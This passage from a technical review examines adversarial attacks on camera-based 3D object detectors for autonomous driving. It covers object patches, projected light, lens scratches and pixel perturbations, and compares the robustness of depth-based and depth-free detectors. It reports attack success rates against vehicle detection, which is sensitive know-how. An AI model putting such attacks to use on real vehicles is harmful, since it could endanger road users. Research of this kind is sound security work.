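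An attacker can also use projected light instead of print. In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025) shone patterns on objects in a 1/12-scale model of a room to try to make them vanish from the depth map. They measured how much of the depth difference between object and background remained, from 1 for a fully present object to 0 for one that had disappeared. The value fell to 0.312 on the small version of Depth Anything v2, a much newer network than Monodepth2, so a larger and more modern training set evidently does not remove the problem. But the test used a tiny indoor scene, and Kusakabe and colleagues concede that the projected patterns are strong and easy to notice. *DepthCloak* tests projection on real vehicles in real driving and reports that over 80% of attacks succeeded.

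### When a 3D detector uses the attacked depth

Except for π-Jack, the attacks described so far provide evidence only about depth maps. To conclude that depth is a weak point of 3D object detectors, researchers also need to run a detector on the attacked depth estimates and measure how its detections change.

Cheng and colleagues tested this weakness in the setting most favourable to the argument. They converted each depth map into a cloud of 3D points, known as pseudo-LiDAR, and fed it to PointPillars, a detector built for laser data. PointPillars detected the unpatched vehicle in all 100 scenes. With a patch covering one ninth of the vehicle's rear, it missed the vehicle in 95% of scenes when Monodepth2 estimated the depth, 93% with DepthHints and 98% with Manydepth. With a patch covering a third of the rear, it missed the vehicle in every scene with all three models.

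They also drove three routes behind a real vehicle. Without the patch, the average depth error was 0.64 m and the detector found the vehicle in 90.70% of 1,291 frames. With the patch, the error was 7.77 m and the detector found it in 5.16% of 1,278 frames.

This is the strongest result in favour of the argument, because PointPillars received only the points, so corrupted depth caused every missed car. The same design limits how far the result applies to other detectors. A pseudo-LiDAR system discards the colours and textures that show what an object is, so it has no other evidence to use when the depth is wrong. BEVDet and BEVDepth keep that information in the image features they place in 3D. The detector also missed the vehicles mostly because their point clouds no longer had the shape of a vehicle, which is a different failure from placing a box at the wrong distance along its ray.

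He and colleagues tested depth networks and 3D detectors with the same attack, SLASH. The attacker makes small scratches on a camera's lens or protective cover. When a bright light such as a headlight hits the scratches, a streak appears in the image near the target vehicle and changes its estimated depth. The scratches cannot change between frames, and they have almost no effect without a suitable light. He and colleagues measured the change in relative depth error, so that any bias the network already had on clean images cancels out.

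On nuScenes images, SLASH shifted the depth networks a long way. The network md4all placed target vehicles up to 32% closer at night, and DCPI-Depth placed them up to 36% further away. The detectors were much steadier:

| Detector | Time | Closer | Further away | Targets lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | day | −2.06% | +3.39% | 8.06% |
| FCOS3D | night | −1.65% | +6.46% | 0.21% |
| PGD-Det | day | −2.05% | +2.87% | 5.76% |
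| PGD-Det | night | −1.93% | +6.15% | 0.75% |
| OVM3D | day | −4.33% | +3.40% | 6.73% |
| OVM3D | night | −7.52% | +8.51% | 0.77% |

OVM3D, another monocular detector, ties its depth estimates to the typical sizes of object classes. Its largest depth shift, 8.51%, puts a car at 30 m off by 2.6 m, enough to fail the 2 m matching threshold. The largest shift for FCOS3D is 1.9 m at the same distance, which just passes. A 36% shift would be 10.8 m and fail at every matching threshold.

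These detectors thus suffer real harm, but several times less than we would expect from the depth networks' results. He and colleagues do not explain the gap. One possible reason is that a detector estimates a single depth from features covering the whole object, together with its class and size, while a depth map has a separate value at each pixel, and a local streak can disturb those values. Another is that the depth shifts cover only vehicles that the detector still found, so the worst failures may be counted as lost targets instead.

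OVM3D looks less stable in the physical tests. He et al. engraved covers with the scratches, mounted two cameras side by side and compared a scratched view with a clean one. At one night-time lighting angle, OVM3D placed the vehicle 16.9% further away in the scratched view than in the clean one. With the headlights pointing straight at the camera, the vehicle went undetected in every frame from the scratched camera and in 6.1% of frames from the clean one. These recordings had no LiDAR, and OVM3D's results for two clean cameras differed by 5.7% in the night-time approach test, but a 16.9% shift is hard to attribute to the equipment.

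None of the three detectors has a depth branch in the sense used here. FCOS3D and PGD-Det predict each object's depth directly, so SLASH supports the argument that estimated depth is a weak point in monocular regression detectors, but it provides no direct evidence about BEVDet or BEVDepth.

In *AdvMono3D*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) present an attack designed to disrupt a detector's depth perception. The attack alternates between three losses, which cover the 2D box, the 3D size and orientation, and the depth. They tested it on four monocular detectors with the KITTI benchmark. For cars of moderate difficulty, average precision fell from 17.11% to 1.37% for DID-M3D and from 16.44% to 1.04% for GUPNet.

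These drops are severe, but they don't show how much of the damage came through depth. An ordinary PGD attack had already reduced the two detectors' scores to 3.05 and 2.23, and *AdvMono3D* gives no results for the depth loss alone or for the combined attack without it. The comparison shows only that the combined attack is stronger than ordinary PGD.

| Attack | Effect on depth | Effect on 3D detection |
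|---|---|---|
| Patch on the object (Cheng and colleagues) | up to 16.84 m on average for vehicles | PointPillars on depth-derived points misses 93–98% of vehicles with the smallest patch |
| Texture over the vehicle (Zheng, Lin and colleagues) | up to 12.75 m on average | not measured |
| Perspective patch (Zheng, Hu and colleagues) | about 10.1 m in physical tests | the supplementary material shows transfer to 3D detection |
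| Projected light (Kusakabe and colleagues) | objects partly vanish | not measured |
| Lens scratches (He and colleagues) | 32% closer to 36% further away | FCOS3D, PGD-Det and OVM3D shift by at most 8.5% on nuScenes |
| Pixel changes with three losses (Li, Liu and colleagues) | not reported separately | average precision of four detectors falls to about 1% |

### Two paths through a depth-based detector

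Lift-Splat detectors such as BEVDet need a separate analysis, because an attack can damage them without changing depth at all. If a perturbation changes a cell's depth weight α by δα and its feature vector c by δc, the lifted feature changes by

δ(αc) ≈ c·δα + α·δc

The first term is the depth path and the second is the feature path. The exact change also includes the product δα·δc, which is negligible only when both changes are small.

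The cell from the earlier example had c = (5, −2) and depth weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 at 10, 20 and 30 m. Suppose an attack shifts the weights to 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 and leaves c unchanged. The feature at 20 m shrinks from (3.5, −1.4) to (2.0, −0.8), while the one at 30 m grows from (1.0, −0.4) to (2.5, −1.0). The total evidence for a car is as strong as before, but half of it is now at 30 m, which is 10 m too far away.

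Suppose the attack leaves the weights unchanged and changes c to (1, −1). The feature at 20 m becomes (0.7, −0.7), and the features at the other two depths also shrink. The strongest feature is still in the correct square, but it no longer looks much like a car.

The depth weights of a cell always add up to 1, so raising the weight of one bin lowers the combined weight of the others. The depth path can therefore only move a feature along its ray, without changing the total. The feature path can change the content of the feature but not how the detector distributes it over the depths. This suggests that the depth path would mainly cause misplaced boxes, and the feature path mainly missed or misclassified objects.

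Feature errors and depth errors can be hard to tell apart in the final boxes, because the BEV encoder and the output stage process the lifted features further. These stages can turn a strange feature vector into a wrong position, or a misplaced feature into a missed object, for instance when the upper half of a car lands in one BEV grid square and the lower half in another.

The depth branch also computes α from the same image features that determine c. An attacker who follows the gradient of the loss acts through whichever of the two does more harm at each step, usually some mixture of both. Zhu and colleagues measure how much an attack changes the backbone's image features, but a large change there cannot show whether α or c matters more, because both depend on those features.

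Their results do show that a detector with no depth branch can still fail badly. Under a single-step FGSM attack with ε = 8, BEVFormer, which has no depth branch, lost 30.6 points of NDS on a scale of 0 to 100, while BEVFusion, which uses Lift-Splat depth, lost only 10.0. The comparison is uneven because BEVFusion also receives LiDAR data. Even so, blaming the depth branch for the fragility of camera detectors leaves BEVFormer's large loss unexplained.

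### Replacing the predicted depth

The most direct evidence on how much a Lift-Splat detector needs its depth comes from an experiment without any attack. Before they built BEVDepth, Li and colleagues took a plain Lift-Splat detector and replaced its predicted depth weights with other values:

| Depth weights | mAP | NDS | Translation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.282 | 0.327 | 0.768 m |
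| Random, soft | 0.245 | 0.290 | 0.838 m |
| Random, one-hot | 0.176 | 0.224 | 0.922 m |
| Ground truth from LiDAR | 0.470 | 0.515 | 0.393 m |

In the soft version, random weights spread each feature over many depths. In the one-hot version, each feature goes to a single random depth.

The last row is the best evidence that depth matters. With the same images and an otherwise identical design, correct depth raises mAP by two thirds and cuts the translation error by almost half. Depth error is clearly a large part of what limits the detector on clean images.

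The two random rows are evidence against this case. A detector with random soft depth keeps 87% of its mAP, and one with random one-hot depth keeps 62%. Li and colleagues had not expected this. Their explanation is that a soft distribution always places some of the feature at the correct depth, along with a lot of noise at the wrong ones, and the output stage can still use the result. The larger loss with one-hot weights supports this explanation, since most features then never reach the right square.

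The learned depth is poor, which partly explains why random values reduce accuracy so little. Over all points on objects, its average relative error was 3.03, so estimates were off by about three times the true distance on average. When Li and colleagues counted only the best pixel of each object, the error was 0.38. The detector evidently relies on a few good pixels per object. An attack could greatly increase the average depth error without affecting those pixels, and detection might hardly change. It could also ruin only those pixels, which would barely change the average.

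An attack on depth could lower mAP by more than the 0.037 lost with random depth, so the random rows don't measure robustness. Li and colleagues fixed the random weights before training and kept the same weights for testing, which let the rest of the network adapt to them during training. It could learn to ignore misplaced features and find objects from the portion that landed correctly. An attacker changes the depth of a finished network, which has learned to rely on its depth branch and can't adjust.

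Random errors are also less harmful than errors an attacker chooses. Random errors scatter a car's features over many squares, where the features look like clutter. An attacker can shift all the features in the same direction to form a convincing car 10 m behind the real one. But the attacker must stay within the budget ε and may not be able to move the weights that far. The experiment therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on the damage from an attack on depth. The detector in the ground-truth row isn't robust either, because an attack on the features would still work.

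A second replacement experiment gives a different result for detectors that have another source of distance information. *Lift-Attend-Splat* (Gunn, Lenyk and colleagues) tested BEVFusion on clean images. The detector reached an mAP of 68.5 out of 100 with its own learned depth, 68.4 with LiDAR depth instead, and 68.5 with every feature spread evenly over all depths. Training the depth branch to be more accurate did not help either. The strongest depth supervision reduced the relative depth error from 2.75 to 0.16, but mAP fell to 64.6.

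Gunn and colleagues suggest that the LiDAR features already show where objects are, so the network can suppress camera features that are put in the wrong place. A camera-only detector has no LiDAR features to rely on, which presumably explains why true depth improved Li and colleagues' model so much more. Predicted depth is a serious liability only if the rest of the detector depends on it, and a car that has LiDAR or makes good use of earlier frames may depend on it less.

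### An attack with the depth held fixed

No published study appears to have attacked one of these detectors while holding its depth at the clean or true value. The claims about depth come mainly from a comparison by Xie and colleagues, whose attacks act through the whole network. Holding depth fixed would be fairly easy in BEVDet or BEVDepth, because their depth weights are explicit and can be replaced.

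One would run the detector on a clean image and on an attacked copy, and store the depth weights and feature vectors from both. The lift step can then combine them in four ways:

| Depth weights from | Features from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| clean image | clean image | normal score |
| attacked image | attacked image | score under the full attack |
| clean image | attacked image | damage through the features alone |
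| attacked image | clean image | damage through the depth alone |

If depth is the weak point, restoring the clean depth weights should recover most of the lost score, and combining attacked depth weights with clean features should reproduce most of the damage. If the score stays low with clean depth weights, the attacked features are enough to break the detector. Each might also be enough on its own, in which case protecting only the depth branch would achieve little.

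As well as swapping the parts of one finished attack, a fair test would compute a new attack for each path, with the same budget and number of steps, while the other path keeps its clean values. An attack optimised against the whole network may have used mostly the depth path because it was slightly easier to attack, and barely explored the feature path.

Using true depth instead of clean depth would change the question slightly, to how fragile a detector would be if it made no depth errors. The detector would need to be trained with LiDAR depth, since one trained on its own rough estimates might perform oddly when given exact depth weights.

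The swap is impossible for DETR3D, PETR and BEVFormer, which have no depth weights to hold fixed. A cruder test would work for every family of detector. After the attack, one could move each predicted box along its camera ray to the true distance of its object, then score the boxes again. In the example at the start, this would move the car from 33 m back to 30 m and restore a perfect score. The test would not recover objects that the detector no longer finds, so it could measure only the share of the damage due to wrong distances. If that share were as large for depth-free detectors as for BEVDepth, removing the depth branch would not have removed the weakness.

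## The case for detectors without a depth branch

If estimated depth is a weak point, the obvious remedy is to build detectors that don't estimate it as a separate step. The main evidence that this helps comes from Xie and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, January 2024), who conclude that depth-free approaches "have the potential to show stronger robustness". Their caution is warranted because most of the support comes from a single detector, DETR3D.

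### No depth weights to attack

The argument extends one that the designers of depth-free detectors had already made for clean images. An attacker who shifts the depth weights of a Lift-Splat detector moves a car's features before they reach the BEV encoder, so every later stage uses the misplaced features.

DETR3D does not weight image features by predicted depth. Its initial reference points do not depend on the images, so changing the pixels cannot change where its queries first sample image features. PETR's position embeddings also do not depend on the images, so an attacker cannot change them this way either.

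But an attacker can still change the distance the detector predicts. In the earlier example, DETR3D's queries at 10, 20 and 30 m along a ray all read the same image feature, and the car is at 20 m. To move the detected car back by 10 m, the attacker has to change that feature so that the query at 20 m loses confidence and the one at 30 m gains it. From the second layer on, the reference points can move as well, because by then the queries contain information from the attacked image. Leaving out the depth branch removes one place where a small change has a large geometric effect, but the network still infers distance from appearance, which the attacker controls.

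Xie and colleagues do not test this mechanism separately. They attack whole detectors and compare the final scores.

### How Xie and colleagues ran the attacks

They attacked monocular regression detectors (FCOS3D and PGD-Det), depth-based detectors (BEVDet and BEVDepth) and depth-free detectors (DETR3D, PETR and BEVFormer). Where possible they used publicly released weights, and they trained a few extra models with minimal changes. There were five attack settings:

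| Access | What changes | Goal | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | pixels, ε = 5 | any wrong class | 1 to 50 steps |
| White-box | pixels, ε = 5 | wrong position, heading and velocity | 1 to 50 steps |
| White-box | a patch on each object | any wrong class | patch scale 0.1 to 0.4 |
| White-box | a patch on each object | wrong position, heading and velocity | patch scale 0.1 to 0.4 |
| Black-box | a universal patch | a chosen wrong class | patch scale 0.3 |

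The patch scale is relative to the object's box in the image, so a bus gets a larger patch than a pedestrian.

Each white-box attack matches the detector's predictions to the true objects by the distance between their centres, much as the benchmark does. It then changes the image to raise the loss on the matched predictions. The pixel attacks stop early if no match remains. For the classification attacks, Xie and colleagues first convert every detector's class scores to the range from 0 to 1, so that differences in the scale of the raw outputs don't distort the comparison. For the localization attacks, the loss over N objects is

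L = (1/N) · Σ ( |position error| + |heading error| + |velocity error| )

This formula gives distance no special weight. For a car straight ahead, the attack gains as much from pushing the box a metre sideways as from pushing it a metre further away. It can also gain by corrupting the velocity estimate, which has no effect on mAP. A good score under this attack is therefore only indirect evidence that a detector's distance estimates are hard to corrupt.

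A detector's adversarial score is its average over the four white-box settings and all their severities. To save computing time, Xie and colleagues ran the attacks on nuScenes-mini, a small subset of the dataset, while the clean scores come from the full validation set.

The attacks targeted every frame that BEVFormer received, but only the current frame for the multi-frame versions of BEVDet and BEVDepth, so comparing the single-frame versions of the detectors is fairer.

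### One strong detector and several ordinary ones

These are the adversarial NDS values for the main single-frame models. R50 and R101 are the backbones ResNet-50 and the larger ResNet-101, and VoVNet is another backbone. Class-balanced training samples rare classes, such as motorcycles, more often.

| Detector | Depth branch | Pixel, class | Pixel, location | Patch, class | Patch, location | Average |
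|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | no | 0.1700 | 0.1709 | 0.1797 | 0.2030 | 0.1758 |
| DETR3D, class-balanced | no | 0.1921 | 0.1873 | 0.2021 | 0.2183 | 0.1953 |
| BEVFormer-Base | no | 0.1562 | 0.1390 | 0.1775 | 0.1910 | 0.1585 |
| PETR-R50 | no | 0.1256 | 0.1170 | 0.0887 | 0.1330 | 0.1193 |
| PETR-VoVNet | no | 0.1708 | 0.1321 | 0.1352 | 0.1548 | 0.1529 |
| BEVDepth-R50 | yes | 0.1339 | 0.1626 | 0.1339 | 0.1891 | 0.1493 |
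| BEVDepth-R101 | yes | 0.1436 | 0.1691 | 0.1301 | 0.1751 | 0.1533 |
| BEVDet-R50 | yes | 0.0806 | 0.1244 | 0.1102 | 0.1562 | 0.1069 |
| BEVDet-R101 | yes | 0.1121 | 0.1406 | 0.1176 | 0.1558 | 0.1267 |

DETR3D is the most robust detector in the table. All the BEVDepth and BEVDet models used class-balanced training, so the class-balanced DETR3D is the right one to compare them with. Its average is 27% higher than BEVDepth-R101's, although it also uses much larger images.

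Xie and colleagues find that depth-free detectors generally do better under classification attacks. DETR3D, BEVFormer-Base and PETR-VoVNet all have a higher NDS than both BEVDepth models under pixel and patch attacks. PETR-R50 has a lower NDS than both BEVDepth models, and under patch attacks its score is the lowest in the table. BEVFormer-Base's advantage depends on the metric, because under pixel classification attacks its mAP is 0.0621, against 0.0646 and 0.0726 for the BEVDepth models. Its higher NDS must therefore come from the quality of the boxes it still gets right.

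The advantage of detectors without a depth branch appears under classification attacks, but under pixel localization attacks, BEVFormer-Base and both PETR models score below both BEVDepth models. If depth-based detectors were fragile because attackers could corrupt their depth, we would expect them to do worst under attacks that target position.

The mAP results are even less favourable to detectors without a depth branch. Under these attacks, BEVFormer-Base scores 0.0892 and the PETR models score 0.0786 and 0.0844, all below the 0.0932 of BEVDet-R50, which learns depth without LiDAR supervision. DETR3D without class balancing scores 0.1454, almost the same as BEVDepth-R101 at 0.1455, and only the class-balanced version is ahead, at 0.1543. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that depth-based detectors can outperform some depth-free ones under these attacks if their depth estimates are accurate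 enough.

PETR-R50 averages 0.1193 and BEVDet-R50 averages 0.1069, but these averages evidently include more pixel tests than patch tests, which favors PETR-R50. Weighting the four attack types equally puts BEVDet-R50 slightly ahead, 0.1179 to 0.1161.

Excluding DETR3D removes most of the depth-free models' advantage in robustness. The four other single-frame depth-free models, including a smaller BEVFormer, have a mean adversarial NDS of 0.141, compared with 0.151 for the two BEVDepth models and 0.114 for the three BEVDet models, one of which has a different backbone. On average, these depth-free models are therefore more robust than BEVDet, which estimates depth poorly, and less robust than BEVDepth, which estimates it well.

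Results are similar under single-step FGSM attacks. Attacks on classification left DETR3D with an NDS of 0.2259, PETR with 0.1501 and BEVDet with 0.1427. Attacks on localization left them with 0.2441, 0.1778 and 0.1675. PETR's lead over BEVDet is small, and these tests did not include BEVDepth, which would have been harder to outperform.

DETR3D's result seems to hold in more than one experiment. Zhu and colleagues attacked DETR3D and BEVDepth with a new patch for every object in every frame, and DETR3D scored higher at every patch size they tried. With patches covering 5% of the object's box, DETR3D's NDS was 16.8 out of 100 and BEVDepth's was 9.1.

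Xie and colleagues do not explain why DETR3D does so much better than PETR, but part of the reason may be how the two detectors sample the image. A DETR3D query uses features only from the pixels where its reference point projects. A PETR query attends to every cell from every camera, and the weight each cell receives depends partly on its image feature. An attacker can therefore try to draw a PETR query's attention to the wrong part of the scene by perturbing almost any part of the images. This explanation appears to be untested, but if it is right, DETR3D is robust because of how it samples the image rather than because it lacks a depth branch.

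### How the claim changed

In the first version of their paper, dated 25 January 2023, Xie and colleagues wrote that depth-free approaches "do not show superior robustness". The more favourable wording about their potential appeared in the revised version of 19 January 2024. The published paper gives no reason for the change.

Its results fit both statements. The original statement was about depth-free detectors as a group, which do not beat BEVDepth. The later statement is about what such a detector can achieve, so one good example is enough to support it. PETR's poor results do not refute the later statement, and it is hard to think of a result that could.

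Someone choosing a detector needs to know whether removing the depth branch makes an otherwise similar detector harder to fool. Testing this requires comparing two detectors that differ only in the depth branch. BEVDet and BEVDepth differ mainly in how accurately they estimate depth, but the study has no similarly matched pair in which only one detector has a depth branch.

### Snow, darkness and other natural corruptions

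Stronger support for depth-free designs comes from tests without an attacker. Xie, Kong and colleagues built the RoboBEV benchmark to measure how well detectors perform under natural corruptions, meaning image damage not designed to fool the network. They applied eight corruptions (brightness, darkness, fog, snow, motion blur, reduced colour depth, failed cameras and lost frames) to the nuScenes validation images, each at three severities. Shaoyuan Xie is the first author of both this study and the adversarial one, so the two are not fully independent.

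One of their measures is the resilience rate, which is the NDS under a corruption, averaged over the three severities, divided by the clean NDS. DETR3D has a clean NDS of 0.4224 and an average of 0.1913 under snow, so its resilience rate for snow is 45%. Some of the results, in per cent:

| Detector | Depth branch | All eight corruptions | Snow | Darkness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | no | 70.8 | 45.3 | 66.0 |
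| PETR-R50 | no | 61.3 | 38.7 | 42.9 |
| BEVFormer-Base, multi-frame | no | 60.4 | 35.9 | 48.6 |
| Sparse4D, multi-frame | no | 55.0 | 41.5 | 46.2 |
| BEVDepth-R50 | yes | 56.8 | 21.3 | 43.3 |
| BEVDet-R50 | yes | 51.8 | 16.6 | 29.2 |
| SOLOFusion, multi-frame | yes | 64.5 | 25.6 | 48.8 |

Xie, Kong and colleagues report how much of its score each of 22 detectors kept in snow. Every depth-free detector kept at least 35.9%, and every depth-based detector kept at most 30.5%.

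They attribute this to depth estimation. They compared BEVDepth's depth predictions for clean and corrupted versions of the same images, and found that snow and darkness changed the predictions most. These corruptions also caused BEVDepth's largest losses in detection. But snow and darkness hide objects as well as distorting their apparent distance, so damaged image features could cause both the changes in predicted depth and the losses in detection. Snow is also the worst corruption for DETR3D, which has no depth branch but still loses more than half its score.

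The overall rates separate the two families less clearly than the snow results do. The depth-free Sparse4D retains a smaller share of its score than the depth-based BEVDepth. SOLOFusion, also depth-based, has the lowest corruption error of all the detectors, a measure that compares a detector's lost NDS points with DETR3D's. Xie, Kong and colleagues leave SOLOFusion out when they compare the two families because it combines features from 16 frames, many more than the other detectors use.

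Starting weights account for part of the gap. Many of the depth-free detectors started from FCOS3D's weights, while the standard BEVDet and BEVDepth models did not. When Xie, Kong and colleagues started BEVDet-R101 from the same weights, its resilience rate rose from 53.1% to 56.4%, and its rate in darkness from 28.8% to 36.9%. It still trailed most depth-free detectors, including PETR-R50, which did not start from those weights.

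Adding corrupted images to the training data had a much larger effect:

| Detector | Resilience rate, normal training | Resilience rate, corrupted images added |
|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 70.8% | 85.1% |
| PETR-VoVNet | 65.0% | 85.6% |
| BEVFormer-Base | 60.4% | 74.3% |
| BEVDet | 58.5% | 82.1% |

BEVDet's deficit to DETR3D shrank from 12 points to 3, and BEVDet overtook BEVFormer, although BEVFormer's absolute scores under corruption remained higher. The added images had the same kinds of damage as the test images, so these figures don't measure robustness to unfamiliar damage. They show, however, that most of the original gap between BEVDet and DETR3D was not an inevitable result of having a depth branch.

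Zhu and colleagues offer a different explanation for the advantage of depth-free detectors. They tested twelve corruptions and found that detectors with Transformer blocks were more robust than purely convolutional ones. Among their camera detectors, DETR3D and BEVFormer are Transformers without a depth branch, while BEVDet and BEVDepth are convolutional networks with one, so both explanations predict the same ranking for these four.

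Even then, the ranking varied with the corruption. BEVDepth had a lower mAP than DETR3D on clean images but a higher one under five of the twelve corruptions. Its lead was largest under glass blur, which resembles looking through frosted glass, where it scored 22.8 out of 100 against DETR3D's 16.6. Under heavy pixelation, BEVDepth scored 31.6 and DETR3D 28.6.

### Why corruption results do not predict attacks

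A detector that copes well with snow or noise is not necessarily harder to attack. Xie, Kong and colleagues draw this distinction themselves, describing adversarial robustness as a matter of the worst case and natural robustness as a matter of the average case. The results of Zhu and colleagues show how far the two can diverge. These are the mAP values, out of 100, for the same five camera detectors under random Gaussian noise and under patches computed separately for each object in each frame, covering 5% of its box:

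| Detector | Clean | Gaussian noise | Adversarial patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 29.8 | 2.7 | 8.4 |
| BEVDet | 29.2 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| BEVDepth | 33.2 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| DETR3D | 34.7 | 15.7 | 6.0 |
| BEVFormer | 37.0 | 16.5 | 4.9 |

FCOS3D had the lowest mAP of the five detectors under noise but the highest under these patches. It also had the highest mAP at the other patch sizes, from 1% to 10%, and did better than BEVDet and BEVDepth under pixel attacks. BEVFormer had the highest mAP under noise, but a ten-step PGD attack with ε = 1 cut its mAP to 6.3, among the lowest of the camera detectors. That attack changes each pixel value by at most 1 out of 255, whereas the noise was strong enough to severely degrade several detectors.

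Zhu and colleagues similarly conclude that Transformers made their detectors more robust to natural corruptions but not to attacks. The RoboBEV results are therefore good evidence that the depth-free detectors tested perform better in snow, but weak evidence about their robustness to attacks.

FCOS3D's result under per-object patches also counts against the argument for depth-free detectors. FCOS3D predicts an explicit depth for every object, so it should have done worse than DETR3D and BEVFormer if explicit depth were the main weakness. It did in the tests by Xie and colleagues, where its average adversarial NDS was 0.1339, against 0.1758 for DETR3D and 0.1585 for BEVFormer-Base. But when Zhu and colleagues used a new patch for every object in every frame, FCOS3D had a higher mAP than both at every patch size. When they used one patch per object class, it had a lower mAP than both at patch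 sizes of 1%, 2% and 5%.

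## The case for more accurate depth

Poor depth estimates can be addressed by removing the depth branch or by improving it. Xie and colleagues are more confident about improving it, and call precise depth crucial for depth-based detectors. Their evidence comes from two pairs of detectors, BEVDet with BEVDepth and FCOS3D with PGD-Det. The second detector in each pair estimates depth better.

### How much there is to improve

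Li and colleagues measured the depth errors of a Lift-Splat detector with and without LiDAR supervision, using points on objects in the nuScenes validation set:

| Depth error | Detection loss only | With LiDAR supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Mean relative error, all object points | 3.03 | 0.23 |
| Mean relative error, best pixel of each object | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Root mean square error, all object points | 19.45 m | 5.78 m |
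| Root mean square error, best pixel of each object | 8.29 m | 4.55 m |

An estimate can be at most 100% too short, so the unsupervised network's average error of 3.03 must come from points that it places several times too far away. LiDAR supervision also cuts the scale-invariant error from 54.58 to 27.62. This measure ignores any uniform stretching of the depths, so the supervised network has learned more about which points are nearer than others, not just a better overall scale.

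The more accurate depth estimates still have large errors. For a car 30 m away, a 23% error is 6.9 m, too much for a match at any nuScenes threshold if the detector used the estimate directly. Even the best pixel is off by 3 m on average at that distance.

Li and colleagues also tested both versions, which were trained on 704 × 256 pixel images, at 640 × 192 and 864 × 320. Both detectors lost accuracy at the new sizes, but the supervised one lost much less. They conclude that a depth branch without its own supervision overfits because most of its pixels never receive useful training, and they suspect that it would also be sensitive to errors in the camera parameters. This is some evidence that depth supervision makes a detector more stable when its input changes, though these changes were not adversarial.

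### Why accuracy might help under attack

An attacker has to corrupt only a few depth estimates per object if the detector relies on a few pixels with accurate depth. When most pixels on a car have roughly the right depth, the attacker has to corrupt more of them with the same limited perturbation budget.

Supervision may also widen the gap between the score for the correct depth and the scores for the others. Lift-Splat detectors compute a score for each depth bin and turn the scores into weights with a softmax, which exponentiates them and rescales the results to add up to 1. The earlier cell had weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 at 10, 20 and 30 m, where 20 m is correct. If an attack raises the score for 30 m by 1.5, the weights become 0.06, 0.41 and 0.53, and most of the feature ends up at the wrong depth. If supervision had instead produced weights of 0.01, 0.97 and 0.02, the same attack would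 leave 0.91 at 20 m, and the attacker would have to raise the score for 30 m by about 3.9 to make the two weights equal.

This protection is real only if the supervised network bases its depth estimate on better evidence. A network can also become more confident by doubling all its scores, but this doubles the attacker's changes to them too. The wrong bin then overtakes the right one at the same pixel perturbation, and once it does, less of the feature stays in the right bin. If an attack raises the wrong score by 2.5 in the original cell, 22% of the feature remains at 20 m. With all scores doubled, the same attack leaves only 8% there. Experiments are needed to determine which of the two happens in BEVDepth.

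Better depth could help against classification attacks too. If features of the same car land in the same place on the BEV map, the detector has a clearer object to recognise. Li and colleagues measured what share of the map locations that should signal an object scored above a threshold. Depth supervision raised the share from 42.28% to 45.23% at a threshold of 0.3, and from 5.12% to 8.20% at 0.7. The detector starts with more high-confidence detections, and an attacker has to lower their scores further before they disappear.

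### BEVDet against BEVDepth

Xie and colleagues tested BEVDepth and BEVDet under several pixel and patch attacks and averaged the results. With the ResNet-50 backbone, BEVDepth has an adversarial NDS of 0.1493 and BEVDet has 0.1069, which is the 40% improvement they highlight. With the larger ResNet-101, the scores are 0.1533 and 0.1267, a gain of only 21%. The gains in mAP are closer together, at 46% with ResNet-50 and 34% with ResNet-101.

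The smaller figure may be the fairer one, because Xie and colleagues trained both ResNet-101 models themselves, which should make their training more alike than that of the ResNet-50 models, for which they used public weights. Part of either gain also comes from BEVDepth scoring about 8% higher on clean images. BEVDepth keeps 37% of its clean NDS with both backbones, while BEVDet keeps 28% with ResNet-50 and 33% with ResNet-101.

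BEVDepth is ahead under every type of attack. Its lead in NDS over BEVDet is:

| Attack | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel, class | 66% | 28% |
| Pixel, location | 31% | 20% |
| Patch, class | 22% | 11% |
| Patch, location | 21% | 12% |

The largest gains come under pixel attacks on the class, although better depth might be expected to help most against attacks on location. This fits the finding that supervision improves classification. It could also mean that BEVDepth simply has better features, and that its better depth is only one sign of them.

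Zhu and colleagues find the same order in milder conditions. BEVDepth has a higher mAP than BEVDet under all twelve of their natural corruptions, and in nine of them its relative lead is larger than on clean images. BEVDepth also stays ahead when they compute a new patch for each object in each frame. With patches covering 1% of the object's box, BEVDepth's mAP is 13.3 out of 100 and BEVDet's is 10.1. With patches covering 10%, the values fall to 1.7 and 1.1.

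### Weak and strong attacks

The lead over BEVDet does not survive a strong pixel attack. Zhu and colleagues ran PGD with ten steps at seven budgets. They also retrained both detectors on images of twice the width and height, since BEVDet and BEVDepth normally use smaller images than their rivals. The table shows NDS out of 100:

| ε (pixel scale 0 to 255) | BEVDet | BEVDepth | BEVDet, high resolution | BEVDepth, high resolution |
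|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 37.2 | 40.4 | 41.0 | 43.9 |
| 0.1 | 26.2 | 29.8 | 26.7 | 31.2 |
| 0.2 | 19.9 | 25.5 | 20.1 | 26.4 |
| 0.5 | 11.9 | 12.7 | 15.0 | 18.2 |
| 1 | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.8 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 5.2 | 4.4 |

BEVDepth leads BEVDet by 3.2 points on clean images and by 5.6 points at ε = 0.2. The lead falls to 0.8 points at ε = 0.5 and 0.2 points at ε = 1, and the scores are equal at ε = 8. At high resolution, the lead persists to a somewhat larger ε, but BEVDet is slightly better from ε = 2 onward.

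The mAP of the standard models follows a similar pattern. BEVDepth's relative lead grows from 14% on clean images to 26% at ε = 0.2, then shrinks to 12% at ε = 1. At ε = 2 both detectors have an mAP of 1.8. So BEVDepth resists weak attacks better than its higher starting accuracy would predict, and this is the best evidence for the claim about accurate depth. Under strong attacks, both detectors' accuracy is too low for a useful comparison. I would not read much into the reversal at high resolution either, because the difference is less than one point and both detectors have failed.

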